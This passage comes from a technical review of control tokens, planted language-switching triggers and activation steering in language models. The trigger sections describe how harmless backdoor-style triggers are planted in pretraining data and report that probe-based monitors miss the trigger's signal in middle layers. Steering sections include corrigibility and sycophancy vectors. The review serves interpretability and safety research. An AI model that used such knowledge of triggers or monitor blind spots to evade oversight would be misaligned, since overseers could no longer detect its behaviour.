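The composition token was trained only on pairs of behaviours, so its results with three behaviours show generalisation. The merged adapters are LoRA weights that Radevski and colleagues trained separately for each behaviour and then averaged. They worked far worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. Activation steering scored near zero and produced broken text, rated 1.1 out of 5 for quality. This shows that these particular vectors could not enforce exact word counts and formats, but it probably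 doesn't show much about steering in general.

The tokens' advantage over written instructions also depends on the model. On Llama-3 8B and Gemma-3 4B, the tokens did slightly worse than instructions, whether two or three behaviours were requested. Using both together helped considerably, raising the two-behaviour result on Llama-3 8B from 67.8 per cent with instructions alone to 76.3 per cent. The tokens and instructions may partly work through different computations, or repeating a request may simply be more effective than making it once.

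Radevski and colleagues then compared the learned vectors with the embeddings of ordinary words. The French token was closest to "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The length tokens were closest to numbers such as 50 and 70. The composition token was not close to any word, with a similarity of about 0.1 to its nearest neighbours.

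The locations of the trained embeddings don't establish that the behaviour tokens reuse existing meanings or that the composition token is something new. Each behaviour token started as the average embedding of the words in its instruction, so the French token was near "French" before training began. The composition token started at zero, and a penalty during training kept it at right angles to the behaviour tokens. Radevski and colleagues acknowledge that its isolation is therefore expected. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, a composition token that started from the word "and" did about as well on new pairs as one that started at zero (70.8 per cent compared with 69.1). Its location therefore seems to depend largely on the starting point and the penalty. Embeddings are also only the input to the first layer, so two distant vectors could still lead to similar activations in later layers.

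### Fine-tuning around a learned token

When training also changes the model's weights, the model can adapt to the token. Inoculation prompting places a label asking for an unwanted behaviour before training examples that contain it, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the label and shows less of it when the label is absent. The label is usually an English sentence. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced it with a new token. They first trained the token's vectors to stand for the unwanted behaviour while the model was frozen, then froze the vectors and fine-tuned the model with the token as the label.

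They compared the model's internal state after the token with its state after each of about a thousand prompts of ordinary text. Some prompts brought two of their three models close to the token's state before fine-tuning, but none did after fine-tuning on reckless advice about sport or money. When they skipped the first stage and fine-tuned with an untrained token, ordinary text could reproduce much more of that token's effect. An English label has no such separation from ordinary text, because anyone can type it.

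Testing a thousand prompts can't rule out that some other text would come close to the token's effect, and different internal states can lead to the same behaviour. But the change during fine-tuning shows that results from frozen models don't necessarily carry over to models whose weights are trained, because training can move a token's effect away from anything that ordinary language produces.

### Triggers and language heads

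The most detailed evidence on tokens trained along with the weights comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining text. Some English documents switch to French after a three-word Latin phrase, and others switch to German after a different phrase. Language is convenient to study because it is easy to measure and the models already have ordinary mechanisms that determine the output language.

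Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether a trigger works through the attention heads that normally carry the output language. To find the trigger heads, they ran the models on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They patched each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the heads that normally carry the output language, they patched from runs on French or German passages into runs on English passages, with no trigger in either.

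They then compared the ten most effective heads in each list using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both lists by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten that share *n* heads have an index of n / (20 − n). The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and languages, so the lists shared between three and six heads. Random lists would average less than 0.01. For comparison, Davidson and colleagues' lists of 20 heads for written instructions and for worked examples have an index of 0.21 in the smaller Llama models and 0.11 in the larger ones. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the overlap between trigger and natural language heads is not small compared with the overlap between these two ordinary kinds of prompt.

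The overlap alone doesn't show that the heads carry the same information after a trigger as after ordinary text. Many of the natural language heads were the same for French, German, Italian and Spanish, so they seem to handle output language in general. Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its output after a trigger with its output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German, it was closer to zero. At least in these heads, the trigger and ordinary text produce partly the same signal for a given language.

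Removing the shared heads gave less consistent results. For German, it made the models much worse at predicting the continuation than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and with ordinary German context. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models redundant ways to produce it. That is plausible, but the claim is still weaker for French. Patching shows that the shared heads can promote French, but the larger models don't depend on them to produce it.

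### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model, which they number from 0 to 31. Their measure *D* is the average score the model gives to a set of typical French tokens minus the average for typical English ones. They destroyed the trigger by replacing its embeddings with random noise, restored one component at a time from an intact run, and calculated

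recovery = (D_restored − D_destroyed) / (D_intact − D_destroyed)

A component with a recovery of 100 per cent would bring back the whole preference for French by itself.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the input. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The order of the trigger's three words hardly matters, since five of the six possible orders switched the language at least 96 per cent of the time, and the exact reverse did so 70 per cent of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly destroyed the effect. So the early heads seem to detect each word separately and then add the results.

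The signal then stays at the last position for most of the remaining layers, and no MLP there adds to it. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French sentences correctly at every layer. But on triggered prompts, they assigned almost no probability to French between layers 17 and 26, and classified the state as French only at the end. The signal must still have been there, because replacing the state at the last position with a corrupted one removed nearly all of the trigger's effect at every layer. The MLP in the last layer then produced most of the preference for French, with a recovery of about 63 per cent.

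Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger's signal in the middle layers as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the route itself. They computed the French direction from the differences between paired sentences, but these differences agreed with one another only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the trigger's signal is hardest to see, the differences did not share a stable direction, so there is no clear French direction to compare the signal with.

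The probes learned to recognise text that is already French, but a triggered prompt is still in English and Latin when the model reads it, and only the continuation will be French. The probes might be just as likely to miss an ordinary English request for an answer in French. The result shows that a monitor looking for signs of French text would miss the trigger, but it doesn't show that the trigger works through a mechanism that ordinary requests don't use.

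### Whether the two findings conflict

Lasnier and colleagues found that triggers use the model's language heads, and Kulumba and colleagues found a signal that the model's language probes can't detect. These findings can be reconciled because they mostly concern different layers. In the 8B model, the heads that stand out for both the French trigger and French text are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. The trigger signal can therefore pass separately through the middle layers and still produce its effect through heads that ordinary French also uses. Both studies also found that trigger recognition happens in the early layers.

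The two studies agree less on how much the late heads contribute. Apart from the last MLP, the largest contribution that Kulumba and colleagues found came from attention in layer 17, with a recovery of about 22 per cent that varied widely between prompts. They did not single out layers 27 and 30. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues found common to the French and German triggers included one in layer 17, but it was not among the three most obvious heads shared with ordinary French. The studies corrupted the trigger in different ways and measured different outputs, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. The late heads may indeed be shared but account for only a modest part of the switch to French.

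Kulumba and colleagues' conclusion that the last MLP handles both the trigger's signal and natural French is also partly an inference, though the probes do identify both as French in the final layer. A more direct test would measure how much that MLP contributes when an English prompt asks for French, and compare its output then with its output when the trigger is present.

### Features that detect and features that control

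A third study of the same models allows a finer comparison. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, the kind of network from which Castillo and colleagues derived their labels. An autoencoder turns an activation *x* into non-negative feature strengths h_j, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activation as

x̂ = b + Σ_j h_j d_j

Here *b* is a fixed vector and d_j is the direction of feature *j*. An experimenter can remove a feature by setting its strength to zero before the reconstruction, or add a multiple of its direction to the activations of an ordinary prompt.

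Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or a sample of pretraining text. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison text. They then tested whether removing features stopped the trigger from working and whether adding them made the model switch languages without a trigger.

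Many features detected the trigger without controlling the switch to French. In layer 15 of the 8B model, the best features from the attention output, the MLP and the residual stream all had F1 scores of 1.0 or just below. Adding the attention feature that detected the trigger perfectly, or others from the same autoencoder, produced French on at most 1 per cent of English prompts, and removing them did not weaken the trigger. In the strongest residual stream run, by contrast, adding one feature produced French on 89 per cent of English prompts, and removing the leading features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82 to 3 per cent. These are the best figures from several training runs, so a typical autoencoder would do less well.

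For German, removing features in the same layer lowered the rate from 92 per cent to zero, but adding them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that one direction was not enough because German made up less than 1 per cent of the models' training text. Another reason may be that the direction represents the presence of a trigger without specifying which one, since the same feature was the best detector of both triggers in that run. Adding it might then push the model towards French because French is its stronger second language.

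Features from autoencoders trained without triggers complicate the explanation about scarce German. One switched 93 per cent of English prompts to German, and another switched 91 per cent to French. The model therefore has a direction in layer 15 that is sufficient for German, but the features picked out by the German trigger did not supply it. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16 per cent of the time and the German trigger never worked. The trigger signal may lie outside the model's ordinary language features. However, some autoencoders trained with triggers failed in the same way, so the reconstructions may just have been too crude.

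This study is especially useful for deciding between the two earlier ones because it compares triggered prompts with translation requests. Several features that are active after a trigger but rarely on a translation request also lie on the causal path to French. This supports a partly separate route through the middle layers, without relying on language probes or a well-defined French direction. The support is limited because Antoun and colleagues removed sets of features that also included less selective ones, and they tested removal only on triggered prompts. If ordinary translation needs the same features, the route is less separate than it looks.

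In the final layer, the features that best matched the French trigger detected it poorly. The top one mostly promoted common French words, and about four fifths of its activations were in the comparison text. Adding any of these features produced French on at most 3 per cent of prompts, and removing them did not stop the switch to French. They seem to reflect a language that earlier layers have already determined, as one would expect if the trigger and ordinary French eventually put the model in a similar state.

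### From a trigger to a control token

A model learns the Gaperon triggers in much the same way as the control tokens of conditional training. The training text pairs a signal with a kind of text, and the model learns the connection because it helps predict the next token. This process is the same whether the developer announces the signal or keeps it secret. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a control token for French would also use the late components that the model uses for ordinary French.

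A conditionally trained model sees a control token before nearly every text or sentence, and can come to depend on it. But triggered examples made up only about 0.02 per cent of the sample that Antoun and colleagues took from the pretraining mixture, so the model had to keep its ordinary ways of choosing a language. With too few examples, the model may not learn to link the trigger to the language. In preliminary tests on Apertus, another family of models, they found that a trigger did not reliably switch the model to German when it appeared in just 50 conversations, each repeated twice.

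A dedicated control token is also easier to recognise, because the model can identify it from its embedding alone. The Latin phrases consist of ordinary vocabulary, so the early layers have to combine nine tokens before the model can respond.

Position probably matters more. The Gaperon experiments measured the first token after the trigger, when the last position of the input could hold the whole signal. A control token usually comes at the beginning, with the user's question between it and the answer, so attention has to carry its effect over a longer distance. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* found that its learned vectors worked mainly because the response tokens attended to them directly, and that the vectors did little to change how the model processed the question. Control tokens are therefore unlikely to have the single-position bottleneck that Kulumba and colleagues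 found.

Finally, language is an unusually favourable case for reuse. The models already had heads for choosing a language, which could be compared with the heads a trigger uses, and even so the results for French and German differed. A token defined by a classifier's toxicity threshold or a developer's refusal policy may have no equally clear counterpart in ordinary text. Training could then attach it to several existing representations, or partly to new ones.

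## Steering vectors: adding and removing directions

Unlike a control token, a steering vector requires no training, and making one often takes only minutes. The usual recipe starts with two sets of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

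v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

This is the difference in means. As in the brevity example, the experimenter adds the vector with a chosen strength, here called α:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α weakens the behaviour. The other common operation, directional ablation, removes whatever the activation already contains along the vector:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Here h·v is the dot product and ‖v‖ is the length of *v*. The fraction gives the number of copies of *v* in the activation, and subtracting them leaves the part at right angles to *v*.

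A two-dimensional example shows the difference between adding *v* and ablating it. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) on examples with the behaviour and (1, 1) on those without it, so that *v* is (2, 0). A new input produces the activation *h* = (5, 4). Adding *v* with α = 1 gives (7, 4). For ablation, h·v is 10 and ‖v‖² is 4, so the component of *h* along *v* is 2.5*v*, or (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4).

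Ablation therefore differs from subtracting *v*, which would give (3, 4). Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by whatever amount brings its component along *v* to zero. Zero may not be neutral. In this example, the inputs without the behaviour averaged 1 on the first coordinate, so ablation moves the activation past their average.

### From one pair of words to hundreds of questions

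Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which they had to repeat for each new vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which computes a vector from just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. With this vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90 per cent of its completions at the best layer, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector.

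At first, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) also reported the best results to date on reducing toxicity and on one kind of sentiment change. They withdrew this claim when they revised the paper, originally titled *Activation Addition*, because stronger methods had appeared and the advantage did not hold across datasets. Steering also made the text considerably less fluent.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used many examples and separated reading a concept from controlling it. To read a concept, they asked the model how much of it a text contained, recorded the activation at the last token, and took the differences between the activations for pairs of texts. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which these differences vary most. PCA needs no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the line means "true" and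 which "false", so they used a few labelled examples to determine this.

To control the model, they tried both addition and ablation. They also tried giving each input its own vector, by running the model on it under two opposite prompts and taking the difference in activations. These contrast vectors require extra runs of the model for each answer, but they steered much better than a fixed vector. This was early evidence that a single vector for all inputs leaves out something useful.

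For contrastive activation addition, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) returned to a fixed vector and used more uniform examples. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* describes how they used hundreds of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran the model on each question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and recorded the activation at that letter. Because the two versions differ in only one token, subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what is specific to the question. They then added the average difference at every position after the user's prompt.

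In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction or modification) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer on these questions from 0.63 to 0.60, but increased sycophancy in open-ended answers.

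### Layer, position and strength

Steering usually works best in the middle layers, probably because earlier layers have not yet computed the concept and later ones leave too little computation for the change to take effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in early layers separated only by whether the answer was A or B, and began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model. The most effective layer in the 7B model was the 13th of 32. The wedding vector was most effective at layer 6 of the 48 in GPT-2-XL, perhaps because simple topics need less processing.

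Any fixed layer is a compromise between inputs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, tried every layer on each input for 13 behaviours. They used a common measure called steerability. For each strength, they calculated the model's preference for the desired answer,

m = log p(desired answer) − log p(opposite answer)

and then fitted a straight line to *m* as α increased. Steerability is the slope of this line. Using each input's own best layer raised average steerability by 55 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 86 per cent in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These gains are a ceiling, because Gadgil and colleagues chose the layers after seeing how each input responded. But a small network that predicted the layer from the prompt alone also beat the fixed layer, so some of the variation is predictable.

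Researchers agree less about where in the text to add the vector. Turner and colleagues added it at the beginning of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token after the prompt, and others add it only to the first few tokens of the answer.

Steering strength has an upper limit in practice. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made open-ended text worse, and kept to a smaller range. The effect of a given α also depends on the length of the vector. Stolfo and colleagues rescaled their vectors to length one. If *v* in the two-dimensional example were rescaled this way, α would have to be 2 to have the same effect as α = 1 with the original *v*. Turner and colleagues' usual multipliers of 3 to 20 therefore don't necessarily steer more strongly than Panickssery and colleagues' multipliers of 1 or 2.

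### Where the activations come from

It seems natural to build a vector for emoji from answers full of emoji. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that this is one of the worst options. They tested vectors for 20 targets, including mentioning dogs, sounding angry, refusing and talking nonsense, on three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. They kept the methods for constructing and adding vectors the same and varied only the text the model read and the tokens at which they recorded its activations. The steered model then answered unrelated questions. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. These are the average success rates in per cent:

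| Text the model read | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Answer only | 21.6 | 19.8 |

The best source for the vector is the model's state when it is about to answer a prompt that contains no emoji-filled answer, such as "Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style" followed by a question. Ye and colleagues conclude that good vectors come from states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than from states after it has done so.

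Averaging over a prompt and its answer also works fairly well, which seems to count against this explanation. They reply that a model in the middle of an emoji-filled answer is also about to write more emoji, so the average includes some of the useful states. To separate the states before the model writes something from those after, they used tasks that end with a single word, such as giving the antonym of "big". Once the model has written "small", it has nothing left to prepare. On these tasks, vectors from states just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it.

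They also removed the component along a direction computed from states just before the behaviour from the vectors averaged over prompts and answers. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The drop confirms that the vectors contained some of that direction. It is weaker evidence that preparation is what matters, because removing any direction known to steer well should make a vector less effective.

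A model's state just before the behaviour also reflects the question and the opening words of the answer. Ye and colleagues therefore subtracted the state from a matching prompt that had the same question and opening words but no instruction or examples calling for the behaviour. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success of difference-in-means vectors from 60 to 86 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, from 35 to 55 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 73 in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures use the best combination of layers and strength for each condition, so they overstate what an operator would get from settings chosen in advance. In a separate check, they chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, and prompt-only sources still did better than answer-only ones.

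### Why vectors fail on some inputs

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term "anti-steerable" for inputs on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. For many behaviours, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Some of the variation came from the form of the question, since models were easier to steer towards certain answer options. The examples used to build the vectors were balanced between options, so this bias must have come from elsewhere.

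Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations. He made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. About a third of all answers moved in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

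One good predictor of steerability was how similar the pairs' differences were in direction. Suppose two pairs differ by (2, 8) and (2, −8). Averaging these differences gives the steering vector (2, 0), which describes neither well, because each is about four times as long and points mostly at right angles to it. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable.

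The other predictor was how well the two groups of activations separated along the vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances are calculated from the examples' positions along the vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the group means were 3 and 1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ is 4 and they hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, then d′ is 1. Many examples without the behaviour then lie further along the vector than some examples with it, so a push of fixed size cannot suit them all.

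Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar relationship in six newer models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, and almost as strongly after they controlled for dataset or layer. An experimenter can therefore estimate from the examples alone whether a vector is likely to work, at least on multiple-choice questions.

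It is less clear why poor separation goes with poor steering. Braun argues that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction. But Bhattarai and Alhanai ran a simulation in which every concept had exactly one true direction, and the ratio was still low when other concepts had contaminated the estimated vector. It was high when the estimate was close to the true direction. Low separation can therefore come from a bad estimate even when the concept is linear.

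Braun's vectors had mostly stopped changing by about 150 pairs, so any remaining error is probably systematic rather than random noise that more examples would reduce. He also tried seven kinds of prompt for building the vectors, with and without instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. None was clearly better than the others, and many succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. This suggests the difficulty lies more in the behaviours or the test questions than in the choice of examples.

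In the same comparison, adding an instruction made the pairs agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. The same instruction probably shifts the activations in much the same way each time, whether or not that shift controls the answer. So agreement between pairs is useful for comparing behaviours when the prompts have the same format, but increasing it won't necessarily improve a vector.

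Braun's comparison seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that the source matters a great deal, since some of his prompts stopped just before the answer and others included it. But Braun steered at one layer and measured the model's preference between two answer options, whereas Ye and colleagues judged open-ended text and searched for the best layers and strength for each source. The source may matter more when the model has to keep up a behaviour over a whole answer.

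### Curves, overlaps and sharp directions

A straight line is clearly the wrong shape for some concepts. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's activations for the days of the week lie on a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Thursday would cut across the inside of the circle, where the activations don't correspond to any day.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows how steering in a straight line can go wrong. The researchers studied a model's activations as it predicted numbers from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100, and computed a vector from the activations for a mean of 300 to those for a mean of 700. When they added enough of this vector to bring the predicted mean to 500, the predictions became much too spread out. Moving the activations along the curve through the intermediate means kept the spread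 close to 100.

Raval and colleagues tried something similar for behaviours. Their method maps the activations into a space built from products of coordinates, where a straight line corresponds to a curve in the original space. It computes the difference in means there, shifts the new activation along it, and maps the result back. It then restores the part of the activation that the mapping left out. In two small models, the method worked better than straight-line steering, especially for behaviours whose activations seemed strongly curved.

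They measured curvature by dividing the distance between two activations along the estimated surface by the straight-line distance. The ratio should be close to 1 in a flat space, but it was often much higher. Part of the excess may come from the measurement, because the method is designed to lengthen paths through regions where the networks that estimate the surface disagree. The improvement in steering is more convincing than the ratio.

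Curved methods don't necessarily need labels for every point on the path. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, learn the shape from the activations and then look for the shortest path along it. They treat ordinary steering as the special case in which the space is flat. However, they tested the method mainly on arithmetic, where the possible answers have a natural order that honesty or sycophancy may lack.

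Steering can also be unreliable when every concept is a straight direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than that, some must overlap, and adding one will also change others. Inputs contain different mixtures of concepts, so the part of the vector that changes other concepts may help on one input and interfere on another. According to their analysis, an experimenter can estimate the size of this part for a given input, but not whether it will help. If so, separation could still predict average success for a behaviour but give little guidance about a particular question.

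*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces wrong-way effects to a small part of the steering vector. It calculates how abruptly the model's behaviour responds to small changes of the vector in each direction. Steering only along the most sensitive directions moved behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the condition. Removing these directions from an ordinary vector shortened it by less than 3 per cent in typical settings and made its effect less abrupt, reducing curvature by a median factor of four. Two vectors with a cosine similarity close to 1 may therefore differ in how predictable their effects are.

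These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If the vector is contaminated, the experimenter can use better examples or remove the harmful part. If the concept is curved, steering has to follow a curved path. If the overlaps between concepts vary from input to input, the vector has to vary too, as Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors did. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) notes that difference in means is still the dominant method. Trying it first is reasonable as long as the experimenter measures the average effect and also counts the inputs that move the wrong way.

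### What a successful intervention shows

Steering's success is somewhat surprising because, as Turner and colleagues point out, adding numbers to an imprecisely chosen place in a program's memory would normally produce nonsense. When adding a vector reliably changes a behaviour, later layers must respond to that change systematically. This is causal evidence, but only for the inputs, layers and strengths tested.

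It does not show that the vector is the model's own representation of the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have the same effect. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately

change in output ≈ αJv

where *J* is a matrix describing how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. If there is a direction *w* for which Jw = 0, then *v* and *v* + *w* produce the same change. Suppose that the later layers in the two-dimensional example ignore the second coordinate. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) would then steer equally well, and no test of the output could determine which one the model normally uses.

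To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions at right angles to their vectors for five traits in two models. On average, this made a negligible difference to the output. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with PCA vectors. The two kinds pointed in very different directions but led to similar scores. These experiments are less persuasive than the argument, because two vectors that hardly affect the output would also get similar scores. This is a particular concern for one pair of sentiment vectors, which had a cosine similarity of −0.54 and so pointed in partly opposite directions. Braun's results support the argument better. Vectors built from different prompts for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet every kind of prompt produced vectors that worked on average.

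Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence that a direction matters: correlation, manipulation (such as adding the vector), removal, and restoration after removal. Removal tests whether the direction is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, as in activation patching. Most steering experiments stop at manipulation, but researchers studying refusal have tested both addition and removal.

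Removing a direction gives better evidence about normal computation than adding one, because removal acts on something the model has produced. Mishra and colleagues proved that an added vector almost always creates a state that no prompt would, and later layers may respond to that state in ways they otherwise never would. Removal can also mislead. If concepts overlap, ablating one direction removes parts of others, and the behaviour may disappear because the ablation removed something else it depends on. If the behaviour persists, another pathway may be producing it, as with a null result in patching.

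## What a prompt does to the activations

An experimenter who adds a steering vector knows exactly what has changed inside the model. To learn what a prompt changes, we can use the comparison that Heyman and Vandeputte make, and subtract the activations without the instruction from those with it:

Δ_i = h_i(with the instruction) − h_i(without it)

Here h_i is the residual stream at token *i* in some layer. Both runs use the answer that the model wrote under the instruction. If each run used its own answer, the difference would also include the effect of the different words.

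Measured this way, Δ_i is the combined effect of the instruction in all layers up to that one. Heyman and Vandeputte also isolate a single layer's contribution. They give the layer the activations from the instructed run, except at the instruction's tokens, where they substitute activations from an ordinary run. The layer then can't take information directly from the instruction, so the change in its output is its own contribution. In three models, layers that contributed a lot alternated with layers that contributed almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question.

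In eight of nine model-trait combinations, the layer that earlier researchers chose for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the next one. This suggests another reason steering vectors work best in the middle layers. By then the model has mostly processed the instruction, so a single vector can replace everything the instruction has added.

### From a simple shift to an affine map

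Cheng and Kriegeskorte asked how complicated a rule has to be to turn a model's activations under one prompt into its activations under another. They kept the material the same and changed the question. For example, a model read a story once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model answers.

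The experiments used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). The six datasets had between 1,000 and 1,920 items each. The texts were short stories, passages in different writing styles, and sentences containing numbers. The images varied in emotion, artistic style or the number of people in them.

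For each layer and pair of prompts, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five kinds of map from the old state *x* to the new one. Each kind includes the previous one as a special case. They fitted the maps on four fifths of the items and measured on the rest how much of the change each one explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error after the map) / (squared change without any map)

In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are vectors, *c* is a number, *Q* is a rotation or reflection, *D* stretches each coordinate separately, *M* is any matrix, and *g* is a small neural network. The third column ranks the maps by how much each adds to R² beyond the map above it.

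| Map | Formula | Added R² | Geometry of the new task | Answers to the new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | most | cannot change | partly recovered |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | third | cannot change | clearly better |
| Rigid, axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | least, about equal with nonlinear | somewhat closer | better still |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | second | nearly recovered | close to the target |
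| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | least, about equal with axis-wise | closest | closest |

"Geometry" here means which items lie close together. When the question is about emotion, two angry stories should have similar states even if one is about a career and the other about travel. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured this by comparing the distances between all pairs of states with the distances implied by the correct answers. To test behaviour, they replaced the state in one layer with the mapped state, let the model answer, and checked whether the answer addressed the new question and was correct. The target was the result of inserting the real state from the other prompt.

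An invented example shows how a translation can explain most of the change and still miss the geometry. Suppose a state has one coordinate for topic and one for emotion, and there are four stories:

| Story | Asked about topic | Asked about emotion | First state after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy, career | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | (8.5, 1.5) |
| anger, career | (0, 1) | (10, 4) | (8.5, 2.5) |
| joy, travel | (4, 0) | (11, 0) | (12.5, 1.5) |
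| anger, travel | (4, 1) | (11, 4) | (12.5, 2.5) |

The average change is (8.5, 1.5). The squared changes add up to 316, and after a translation that moves every state by the average, the squared errors add up to 18. The translation explains 94 per cent of the change. But it can't change the distances between states, because it moves them all by the same amount. The translated states are still four units apart by topic and one unit apart by emotion, while answering the emotion question requires the reverse.

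In this example, stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other would fix the geometry, so the axis-wise map would be enough. In a real model, emotion probably doesn't have a coordinate to itself, so stretching along its direction would require mixing coordinates. The affine map can do this, but the axis-wise map can only stretch or shrink each coordinate separately.

The translation that Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted is the mean state under one prompt minus the mean under the other. This is a difference-in-means steering vector, which helps to explain why such vectors work. But a large R² doesn't measure how much of the shift matters for the task, because the shift also includes anything else that differs between the two questions, such as their wording. Cheng and Kriegeskorte checked this by fitting maps on reworded questions and testing them on the original. After the earliest layers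 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted on the original question, so most of the change there was not due to wording. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this was true only in the deeper layers.

The answers improved at a different point from the geometry. In one set of examples, the experimenters asked LLaVA-OneVision-7B "What is the capital of France?" while showing it photographs, and tried to make it count the people instead. The translation changed "Paris" to "two" even when a photograph showed no people or several. With the rigid map, the answer matched the target for five of seven photographs, and the affine map did no better. A few examples can't settle much, but in the overall results, behaviour also improved most sharply between the translation and the more general maps. A model can apparently give many correct answers before its states have the right geometry.

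The original question also mattered. When it was "Are there people in this image?", the translation alone produced the right count for four of the seven photographs. Such a fixed shift may be enough when the model is already doing something close to the new task.

OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in the early layers than the other two language models, Llama and Qwen. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggested that Llama and Qwen use a simpler internal code for instructions. But the difference could also be due to OPT-2.7B's smaller size, its lack of training in following instructions, or the different prompt format it was given.

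### Strong effects at a few tokens

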